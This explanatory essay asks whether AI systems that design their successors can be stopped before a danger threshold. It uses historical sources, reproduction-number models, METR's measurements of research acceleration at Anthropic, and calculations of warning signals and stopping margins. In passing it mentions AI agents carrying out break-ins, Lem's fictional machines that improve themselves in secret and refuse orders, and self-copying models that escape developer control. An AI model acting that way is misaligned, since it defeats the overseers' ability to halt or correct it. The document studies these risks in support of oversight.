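# Whether machines that design their successors can be stopped at a safe point

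## What does it mean to stop machines that design their successors?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help build other AI systems by writing code, running experiments and suggesting research ideas. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems would do all of this work, designing better AI systems that design better ones in turn. Each machine or model in this line is a generation. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that the idea stayed theoretical for over half a century, that companies have now begun to pursue it, and that many of the people involved ask whether anyone should start it.

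People have long hoped that human designers will let machines design their successors for as long as this is useful, and stop the process while it is still safe. The danger threshold is the level of capability at which a generation could cause catastrophic harm or escape human control. A safe stopping point is a point before that threshold at which people can halt development and hold it there.

### Butler, Good and Lem

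The worry is older than the electronic computer. In an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, later collected in *Canterbury Pieces*, the future novelist Samuel Butler applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution to machines. He suggested that all machines descend from the lever, and that usefulness to humans does for them what natural selection does for animals, only much faster. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He proposed destroying every machine, and argued that if this was impossible, it would prove that "the mischief is already done".

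That reply is too hasty, because people might find it impossible to give up machines even if the machines haven't taken control. They might need them for food and transport, or be unable to get everyone to agree. Still, Butler had noticed that a society can lose the ability to stop long before any machine is able to resist, which a threshold of capability leaves out.

Nine years later Butler, in *Erewhon*, imagined a country that had taken the advice. A professor there writes a treatise against machines. He says he fears no existing machine, only the speed at which machines are turning into something else, and he wants to check them while people still can. The Erewhonians destroy all machinery that has been in use for 271 years or less, a compromise reached in stages after the professor asked for 300, and they forbid all further improvement. The ban leads to a civil war that reportedly kills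 half the population. During the war the anti-machine party uses every known improvement in weaponry, and new weapons appear. The victors burn the engineers' workshops and the books on mechanics. Centuries later, antiquarians have worked out what the wrecked machines were for, but the ban survives because nobody wants to rebuild them anymore.

Readers have never agreed on how seriously Butler meant this, and a satire is not evidence of how a real ban would go. But he did think through where to draw the line, what people would lose by drawing it, and what happens to a principle when the people who hold it are trying to win a war.

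The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its modern form. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, that an "explosion" would then occur, and that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The better-known version, Good (1966), is often dated 1965. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

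Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. A machine that designed AI better than any human but was mediocre at everything else would satisfy the argument's key step, so the process could begin well before anything ultraintelligent exists. The argument also leaves open how large each improvement will be compared with the one before, which is a mathematical question about the returns to research.

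Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that humans need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". As Gizmodo pointed out, people who quote the passage usually omit that condition, and they also omit the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good therefore seems to offer little support to anyone who wants to stop, because he wanted the machine early and relied on the machine itself to explain how to control it.

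Some researchers now propose a modern version of Good's plan, in which AI would take over the study of alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Conitzer objects that nobody can hand this work over completely, because building the machine that will do all further alignment research is itself alignment work. It would be the last alignment work humans ever do, and he doubts that they would do it well while they lack a clear picture of what could go wrong. The same objection applies to Good's plan, because someone has to make the machine docile before it can give any advice.

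In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a philosophical book about the far future of technology, the Polish novelist and essayist Stanisław Lem described technoevolution, the development of technology as a process like biological evolution. Lee Billings explained the mechanism in *The Book No One Read* (Nautilus, 2014). Technical advances protect a society against famines, epidemics and earthquakes, and a better-protected society makes further advances, which protect it further. Eventually knowledge accumulates faster than human brains can interpret it or act on it, a limit Lem called the information barrier. He expected crisis and decline past this barrier. To avoid them and keep control of their fate, he thought people would have to give up control by handing part of their thinking to artificial minds far more powerful than their own, which they would create through processes they did not fully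 understand.

If Lem is right, a civilisation that halts machine intelligence at a safe point must face the barrier with unaided brains, a drawback that Butler did not consider. How much this matters depends on whether the barrier is real, which is a conjecture. One could as easily imagine a society that gets by with the machines it already has.

Lem later turned technoevolution into a story in *Golem XIV* (published in English in *Imaginary Magnitude*). The book consists of lectures by a supercomputer and a fictional introduction that gives the machine's history. The American military commissions one series of computers after another. Its engineers want to cross a threshold past which the machine improves itself, and Lem compares the crossing to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. Past the threshold, the machine starts building itself without telling anyone.

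The builders' aim, as Owczarek (2019), in *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej*, recounts, was an ultimate strategist, and an arms race drove them on. The letters of Golem's name include "Ethically Stabilized", so they had at least a label for alignment. Golem XIV refuses from the start to serve as a strategist. Honest Annie, the last machine they try, finishes its education and cuts itself off from the outside world, because "the highest reason cannot be the lowest slave". (Golem does interrupt its own growth for a time, so that humans can still follow what it tells them.)

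Lem invented these machines and chose to make them indifferent to power, but his humans' behaviour is more believable. They pass the safe stopping point deliberately, because the military is paying to get beyond it and an order to halt just short of it would cancel the project.

The image of a chain reaction can obscure the difference between two thresholds. Lem's is a self-sustaining threshold, past which each round of improvement causes another at least as large without growing human effort. A line of machines may reach this threshold before or after the danger threshold. Human researchers could build a catastrophic machine that has no part in designing anything. A self-improving line could also start and then stall, a possibility Conitzer mentions, leaving somewhat better AI of a familiar kind. A safe stop has to come before the danger threshold. The self-sustaining threshold matters because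 people may have much less time to act once a line is past it.

### How much of the work the machine does

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that build some of the most capable AI models of their time. To make a new generation of models, people choose a design, gather data, buy compute (the computing power that trains or runs an AI system), train the models, test them and decide whether to release them. An AI system can take over these jobs one at a time, so there is no obvious moment when it goes from helping people build its successor to building it alone.

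In October 2026, at a meeting that the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI organised, Conitzer's working group had to say under what conditions it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The members soon found that they needed to agree on what the phrase covered. Does it count if humans still do some of the steps and AI speeds up the overall process? If so, Conitzer thinks it is probably happening already. Does it count if AI does everything else and humans only supply the hardware or approve each proposed step?

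He also tried a small experiment as an ordinary user. He asked a commercial AI system to train from scratch as large a language model (a program that learns to produce text) as its environment allowed. The system did so from that single general request, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and tested several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that had trained it, which is unsurprising given how little compute an ordinary user gets. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps unaided. It doesn't show whether AI can supply the new ideas that a better successor would need.

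In Butler's *Erewhon*, the professor answers the objection that machines which need human help do not really reproduce. He points out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet no one infers that clover has no reproductive system. The bee does not direct how clover develops, and by the same reasoning humans could remain necessary to every generation of AI without directing what later generations become.

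What has to be stopped depends on how much of the work the machine does. If AI only assists, development stops when the researchers stop working. If AI does the research while people supply hardware and give approval, people can stop it by withholding either one. Conitzer worries that approval would be hard to withhold. He suggests that judges who decide on bail already find it hard to go against a computer's label of "high-risk", even though the system is simple and they know the field well. Reviewers who had to overrule a superhuman AI about the safety of its still more capable successor would be in a much weaker position. If a machine could build its successor alone, on compute that it controlled, it could continue even after the researchers stopped working.

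### Abandoning, capping, pausing and pacing

Stopping can mean abandoning a line of development or capping it. Abandoning it means giving it up for good, as Butler's letter demanded for all machinery. A cap leaves existing machines in use and forbids anything beyond a set level. The Erewhonians ended up with a cap. Their cutoff of 271 years has no deep justification, but anyone can tell which side of it a given machine falls on. For a rule that many people must obey, that may matter more than getting the level exactly right.

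A pause is a temporary halt to some or all development of more capable systems, so it needs a resumption condition, which states what must be true before development continues. Such conditions are hard to write. Conitzer's group wanted a concrete and achievable list, and filled a spreadsheet over two sessions. Some entries were practical, such as reducing weaknesses in cybersecurity. One was a guarantee that the AI would not use space probes to seize most of the universe, which Conitzer did not think was a joke. Others required a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems with what is good for humanity. One person had declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. If he was right, a pause that honestly kept to its conditions would last indefinitely and amount to abandoning development. But a pause whose conditions were chosen for being achievable may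 end before it has made anything safer.

Pacing means deliberately slowing improvement without halting it. Suppose the danger threshold is four generations away and each generation takes six months. The machines would reach it in two years. Slowing to one generation a year would delay that to four years. The extra two years could greatly help people working on alignment, or governments negotiating a halt, but pacing alone doesn't set a point at which improvement stops.

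### What a safe stop requires

A safe stop depends on four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A safe point exists: development can rest somewhere short of the danger threshold.
2. People can recognise that point before the line has passed it.
3. Those in charge choose to stop there.
4. The stop holds for as long as the danger lasts.

Someone could be fairly hopeful about each of these four conditions and still expect failure. For illustration, if each condition has a four-in-five chance of being met once the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are met is about 41 per cent.

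Staying at a safe point is harder than showing that one exists. A safe point may seem bound to exist, since if any generation is going to be dangerous, some earlier one must be the last that is not. But if that last harmless generation can already build the dangerous one by itself, or enable a small group with rented compute to build it, the dangerous one could soon follow despite a halt.

Recognition is hard partly because people disagree about what they are looking for. Conitzer thinks his group proposed such different conditions because its members were picturing different outcomes. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly inside computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in terms humans can follow, or AI that understands the world in ways humans could not grasp at all. These people will put the danger threshold in different places.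 There may also be no clear point at which the danger begins. Conitzer says people can create one by defining a red line in advance, so that crossing it becomes a decision instead of something that happens gradually.

In Butler's *Erewhon*, a professor considers a train driver who can stop his engine whenever he likes. The professor says that in practice the driver chooses to stop only where others have decided he should, or when something unexpected blocks the track, because he depends on his employers for food and warmth. The head of an AI company, with investors to satisfy and competitors close behind, is in a similar position.

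Whether a stop holds depends first on who joins it. If one developer or state stops while others continue, people are safe only if the others cannot cross the danger threshold. A joint stop has to include everyone who could cross it, for as long as they could. Erewhon's ban stayed in force after the old machines were rediscovered because by then the Erewhonians had lost interest in them. When a ban on more capable AI began, a great many people would still want that AI and would know roughly how to build it.

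## When does such a sequence begin to sustain itself?

Whether a line of machines can sustain itself depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. Suppose one generation is better than the last by one unit, on whatever scale its builders use, and that this unit helps them improve the following generation by k units. This k is like the reproduction number in epidemiology, the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. It measures the chain reaction to which Lem compared his machines.

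The sequence becomes self-sustaining at k = 1. If k is 0.8, the first unit causes 0.8 of a unit, which causes 0.64, and so on, and the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 units. If k is 1.2, the terms are 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on. The total reaches about 26 units after ten rounds, counting the first unit as round one, and keeps growing. When k is close to 1, nobody could tell from the first few rounds which side of the threshold a line is on. After three rounds, k = 0.95 has produced 2.85 units and k = 1.05 has produced 3.15, yet the first total will approach 20 units and the second will grow without limit.

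Human researchers also add improvements of their own. Suppose they contribute one unit per round. With k at 0.8, the total improvement per round climbs towards 5 units, which is five times what people would achieve alone, but progress is still not self-sustaining. If the people then stop work and leave the AI running, the improvement per round falls to 4 units, then 3.2, and so on, adding another 20 units in total before the process dies out. With k at 1.2, the process would not die out, and stopping it would require switching off the AI researchers too.

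### What the reproduction number consists of

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this threshold using three quantities. The recursive gain is how much a unit of extra capability could raise the productivity of AI research if nothing limited it. Operational closure is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next generation after testing, integration and training. Hardening is how much more difficult the unit makes further progress. The reproduction number is the gain times the closure, divided by the hardening.

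Suppose, using invented numbers, that a unit of capability could make research 30 per cent more productive, that two-thirds of this gain reaches the successor, and that the unit makes the next improvements 25 per cent harder to find. The reproduction number is 0.2/0.25, or 0.8. If the company reorganised its testing so that the whole gain reached the successor, the number would be 0.3/0.25, or 1.2. The company would have crossed the threshold without any change in what its AI can do. The threshold therefore depends on the whole research process, including the human staff, and doesn't correspond to any particular level of capability.

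In the basic model, hiring researchers or buying compute doesn't move the threshold. Either one brings better AI sooner but also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the ratio stays the same. (Compute can still matter indirectly, if it shortens the development cycle or lets more of the gain carry over into research.) Above the threshold, the delay before an improvement comes back as better research limits the speed. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of half a year, an extra gain can grow by at most 44 per cent a year (two rounds of 1.2), however large the workforce. A line can therefore improve quickly while it is below the threshold, or look ordinary for some time after crossing it.

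Burtsev also ran a reference case. His capability scale runs from 0, today's AI, to 1, the limit of the present approach to AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across economically or scientifically important tasks, sits at 0.5, and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure he chose to fit expert surveys that point to about 2050. He assumed that progress gets harder as the limit nears, and that half of any gain gets through at the start and nearly all of it later, with a delay of half a year. He then varied only the recursive gain.

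| Recursive gain | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

With a gain of 0.5, the line never passes the threshold, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years early. With a gain of 3, Burtsev's formula gives a reproduction number that starts at 0.75 and rises slightly above 1 as closure improves. It drops below 1 again when the line is about 30% of the way along the scale, well short of AGI.

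These figures are illustrative, not forecasts of dates. Burtsev says that no direct evidence constrains the gain, the hardening or the rise in closure, and he picked values that would produce different kinds of behaviour. The fixed limit also guarantees that every run ends below the threshold. Still, in every row, feedback shortens the stretch between AGI and superintelligence much more than it shortens the wait for AGI, because it compounds. The time AGI took to arrive would therefore be a poor guide to how long remained before superintelligence.

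Improvements also pass between developers, through publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Suppose each unit of improvement at one of two companies causes 0.7 units there and 0.4 at the other. Neither company is past the threshold alone, but together they are, because each unit causes 1.1 units across the pair. Burtsev modelled several such arrangements. In one, closed laboratories learn little from each other, and the leader starts exactly at the threshold with the others below it. They take 10.4 years to reach AGI and another 6.1 to reach superintelligence. In an open ecosystem, where every developer starts below the threshold but learns a great deal from the rest, AGI takes 9.8 years and superintelligence another 2.8. The open group is faster even though he gave it a fifth less research effort and a longer delay. In a third arrangement, global blocs compete with a fifth more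 effort than the closed laboratories, but with year-long delays and uneven exchange. They reach AGI first, after 9 years, and superintelligence about four and a half years later.

Burtsev also chose the strength of the exchange, so these runs can't settle whether openness is more dangerous than secrecy. But they do mean that a company could examine its own research honestly, find itself below the threshold, and still belong to an industry that is above it. If that company stopped, the others would lose what they had been learning from it. In the two-company example, this would be enough to bring the industry below the threshold, since the remaining company would fall back to 0.7, but with many companies it might not be enough.

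### Returns to research effort

Economists reach the same threshold by asking how much research effort improves the efficiency of AI algorithms, measured by how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. The return to research effort is 1 if efficiency doubles each time effort doubles, and 0.5 if doubling efficiency takes two doublings of effort. While humans do the research, the return determines how fast companies must hire to keep progress steady. Once AI does all of the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips do about twice as much of it. If the return is above 1, this doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency again, and growth speeds up on a fixed stock of chips. If the return is below 1, growth slows.

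Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, applied this reasoning to AI systems that could fully automate AI research. Using evidence on how fast past research had improved algorithms, they concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and that progress might keep accelerating without additional chips. Their conclusion depends on full automation. It also assumes that machines would get the same returns from research as humans did, though the humans were presumably working on easier problems than those that remain.

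In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) studied the loop while humans are still part of it. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They estimated that raising AI capability by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, takes about 15 per cent more efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, each one-point improvement must therefore make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, enough to produce the next point.

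Whether such a sequence sustains itself is mostly guesswork. Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, studies could not show that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between those dates, so a fourfold gain comes to 9 per cent a point, compounded. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a k of about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But AI became much more useful towards the end of that period, so the latest point may have raised productivity more than the average one.

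Technical workers in a survey that Cunningham and colleagues also cite reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The same calculation gives a k of only 0.14 to 0.28 for those gains. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a k between 0.1 and 0.2. Much of the disagreement between the optimists and the sceptics could therefore depend on how far they trust engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them.

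### Does a shortage of compute block the loop?

These estimates assume that companies can make good use of extra AI researchers, but AI research also depends on experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. By Amdahl's law, if half of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes another case, in which Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote so much code that human review became the constraint.

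How much a limited supply of chips slows progress depends on whether better researchers need fewer experiments. Economists have tried to estimate this from changes in the relative price of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Eth and Davidson considered both the cost of experiments and the months it takes to train a model from scratch, and found possible ways around each. Better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI systems that improve algorithms might ease these limits on their own development.

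The objection is harder to answer if algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs, as recent ones have. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With compute at 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 increases capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Automated researchers could keep finding better algorithms, but capability would not rise further without more chips. But perhaps human researchers found methods that suit large runs because their employers kept paying for larger ones, and would have found other methods on a fixed budget.

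The budget isn't fixed either, because better AI brings in revenue that buys more chips, creating a second, slower loop. When Burtsev added physical limits to his model, he assumed that superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of AGI and that usable compute grows by about 28 per cent a year. A hundredfold increase then takes 18 years, so construction could hold back even his slower runs unless there was plenty of spare compute at the start. But by another estimate in Cunningham and colleagues, the stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the same increase takes four years.

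The compute objection makes a runaway within days or weeks look unlikely with the present stock of chips. It gives much less reason to expect the loop to stall permanently. A tight limit on compute would help people who want to stop the loop, since whoever controlled the chips would control it.

### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led under 1 per cent of this work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, but did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

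To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July. Claude investigated how the company carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The AI therefore judged its own contribution. Even perfect grades would not yield k, because Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and still bring the next generation forward by very little if the other three-quarters determine how long development takes.

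A more direct approach is to measure the pace. Anthropic has defined a threshold at which AI would speed up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). It invited METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, to examine the claim. METR spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and published its results on 5 November.

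The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a central estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

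The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes models from other companies, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the benchmarks favour tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff said that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Outsiders can do little to settle these doubts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

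Earlier estimates were lower. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists at least 1.5 in September, then about 1.7, then METR's 1.9. Part of that rise comes from adding newer, unreleased models to the data, so it does not show that research sped up by that much within weeks. The newer models may also explain some of the gap between Anthropic's judgement in August, which concerned its July models, and METR's in November, but not all of it, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has now crossed its line for dramatic acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right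 now*, 2026). In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" that line.

Even a true doubling of the pace would not show that Anthropic had passed the self-sustaining threshold. If people contribute one unit a round, a k of 0.5 is enough to double the pace, which then levels off. Past the threshold, the pace would keep rising even after the company stopped adding staff and chips. Frontier developers are still adding both, so nobody can observe this directly, and one year of faster progress could occur on either side of the threshold.

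Naam argued in September that there was no sign yet of acceleration. METR's figures weaken that argument, at least for one company and for well-defined tasks. His other arguments are stronger. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises them as saying that AI can automate only short pieces of research, and that each further gain will take exponentially more money and compute. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have likewise found that each unit of progress is getting more expensive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years, and that the same jump is coming for research. He could be right, but checking an idea in AI research often requires training a new model, which checking a proof does not.

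On balance, the evidence suggests that k is below 1 but rising. METR saw no obstacle that would halt the acceleration in the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in this and changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

### Which threshold comes first

Because only the danger threshold is a level of capability, a line can reach the danger and self-sustaining thresholds in either order. If the danger threshold is 4 units, a line with k at 0.8 passes it in the eighth round, even though each improvement is smaller than the last. If the threshold is 10 units, that line never reaches it unless people keep adding improvements. A line with k at 1.2 passes 10 units in the seventh round. It takes four rounds to cover the first half of the distance and only about two more to cover the rest.

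Danger may well come before the sequence can sustain itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that fairly limited systems can be difficult to control if people deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to important decisions. In that case, a halt is easier to achieve and maintain, because improvement fades once people stop working on it. But people would lack a warning, and a developer that watched for runaway progress and took its absence as reassurance would continue past the point of danger.

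If the sequence begins to sustain itself before the machines become dangerous, progress speeds up. That may serve as a warning, although Burtsev's model implies that people could miss the transition. But stopping becomes harder, because people have to halt the AI systems doing research as well as the human researchers, and they have to do it when no machine has hurt anyone and each new one is more useful than the last. A month's delay also matters more than it used to, because the machines improve more in that time.

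Different dangers could arrive at different stages. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress may accelerate in software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, well before it does in work that is harder to check. Breaking into computers is largely a software problem, so that danger could arrive midway through the acceleration. AI that could run factories and supply chains without people might come much later.

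The loop may also stop sustaining itself before the machines become dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because AI will probably speed up some parts of AI research more than others. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI reduces one's use to zero, the total falls by half and stays there until someone improves the other. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. A developer could mistake the lull after a spurt for a safe stopping point. But in Burtsev's model a scientific breakthrough immediately raises the reproduction number, so a stop that relied on the lull would last only until the next breakthrough.

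## What signals would show that a dangerous generation is near?

To stop in time, people need to know that danger is close while they can still act. The British historian of science David Collingridge (1980) argued in *The social control of technology* that this rarely happens with new technologies. Early on, people can change a technology easily but cannot predict its effects on society. By the time those effects are plain, too much depends on the technology for anyone to change it easily. He called this the dilemma of control, and others now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

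More foresight would not necessarily help, because the evidence may not exist early on. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that young technologies are still changing, and that their effects become evident only after people have deployed them, scaled them up and built them into the economy. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because developers revise it quickly, its inner workings are opaque, and the same systems spread across many sectors, where one failure can set off others.

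Collingridge thought people should keep technologies flexible and introduce them in small steps, instead of relying on better prediction, so that they could learn from mistakes while the harm was small. That is good advice when people can survive the mistakes. They might not get a second attempt with a generation past the danger threshold, so its designers need some warning before the first serious mistake.

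*Artificial Canaries* argues for choosing early warning signs in advance, partly because they would give the public time to debate what it wants from AI. The title refers to the birds that miners took underground because gas overcame a canary before it overcame a person. A useful signal for AI would likewise have to appear early enough for people to avoid the danger. A trigger is an observation that developers have agreed in advance obliges them to stop.

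### Capability tests and incidents

The most direct signal comes from testing whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, describes a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Testers can check for this ability fairly concretely, but they can't check for dangers nobody has thought of, and they may miss abilities that appear only when users supply better tools or run many copies together.

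A test also covers less than people tend to assume. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. One was a restricted version of an AI research competition, and another involved reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. It did not try to verify compliance with Anthropic's own thresholds or judge whether the model was aligned. A reassuring result would therefore have left open whether the model was safe.

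Tests of public models can also come too late. The models behind the recent speed-up at Anthropic were internal, and the last of them finished training in September or October, according to The Indian Express. Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observes that the acceleration is visible only if you count these internal models. A trigger tied to public release would fail if a company kept its most dangerous model internal and used it to build the next one.

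The choice of test matters too. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a benchmark that covers eleven fields, including cybersecurity, biology and recursive self-improvement. They designed it to be hard for current models, so the best model's score of 12 per cent offers little reassurance. Nobody knows whether danger begins at 20 per cent on such a test or at 90. Unless someone commits to a threshold beforehand, people can read almost any score as a reason to carry on.

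Incidents such as the break-ins that AI agents carried out in 2026 are evidence of what AI systems do with real tools and real lapses in security. They can also change a company's priorities in a way benchmark scores don't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that working time on safety and alignment rose 77 per cent between January and September, and that it grew faster after the July incident.

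Incidents are a late signal, and they give no warning of a catastrophe that has no smaller precursor. They are also useful only if someone notices and reports them. A company that runs twice as many agents should expect about twice as many incidents even if the agents are no more capable, so a trigger based on incidents would need to use the rate per agent, and probably some measure of severity.

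### The length of task a model can complete

Many people follow the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. To estimate a 50 per cent horizon, METR has models attempt a large set of software tasks, fits a curve relating success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes an expert two hours.

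In January, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and calculated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A steady trend appeals to anyone planning a stop because they could use it to estimate roughly when a dangerous generation might arrive.

METR has used the horizon in judging risk. In November 2025 METR considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model with a horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes, to be a low-risk step up from its predecessor. The risks in question were automated AI research and models that copy themselves and survive outside their developer's control. Both seem to require long stretches of competent work, so a short horizon is some comfort. (METR also relied on the absence of important changes in the model's design, training and access to tools.)

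Still, task length is only an indirect measure of danger. A model that can find a serious security flaw in ten minutes, thousands of times a day, could be more dangerous than one that can spend a month writing accounting software. How much harm either could do depends on the defences it meets, which task length does not measure.

The horizon may also be much shorter in real work. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight. By October, therefore, agents succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person perhaps two or three hours. Success rates also varied by type of work, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

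Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes figures like these as evidence that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do. He argues that real work is messier than benchmark tasks and that the gap between the two is widening. He is probably right that the charts overstate current ability, but the trend in the same figures is less reassuring, since success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. We could correct for benchmarks that exaggerated by a constant factor, but if the gap is widening, nobody could say what a given horizon on the benchmark would mean for real work a year later.

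METR has since tried to measure more of what its original tasks left out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

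These tasks might be a better signal of recursive self-improvement than coding is, because a machine that builds its successor has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. If models began to do well on these tasks, that would remove one of the better reasons to think humans are still needed. But experts have to mark the answers by hand, which takes time, and they may disagree. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the METR report behind the update, concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

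### How early a halt has to be ordered

Developers need time to act on even a perfect signal. If capability, measured by task length, doubles every four months, and a developer needs four months to test a model, decide to stop and carry out the halt, capability will double before the halt takes effect. A developer that waits for a reading of half the dangerous level would therefore reach the dangerous level by the time it stopped.

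If the reading may also be too low by a factor of two, a model measured at a quarter of the dangerous level could really be at half of it, and it would reach the full level four months later. The trigger must therefore be a quarter of the dangerous level. If danger begins at tasks of 160 hours, a month of full-time work, the developer has to order the halt when the measured horizon reaches 40 hours.

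This gap is the stopping margin: how far below the danger threshold people must order a halt, given delay and measurement error. In general, the trigger sits at

1 / (*e* × 2^(*t*/*d*))

of the dangerous level, where *e* is the factor by which the measurement may be too low, *t* is the delay and *d* is the doubling time. With METR's 89-day doubling, a delay of four months allows about 1.37 doublings, so capability grows about 2.6-fold. Multiplying by two for measurement error gives 5.2, and the trigger falls to about a fifth of the dangerous level.

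With *e* kept at 2, the formula gives these triggers, as a share of the dangerous level:

| Doubling time | One-month delay | Four-month delay | Eight-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 45% | 32% | 21% |
| Four months | 42% | 25% | 13% |
| 89 days | 39% | 19% | 8% |
| Two months | 35% | 13% | 3% |

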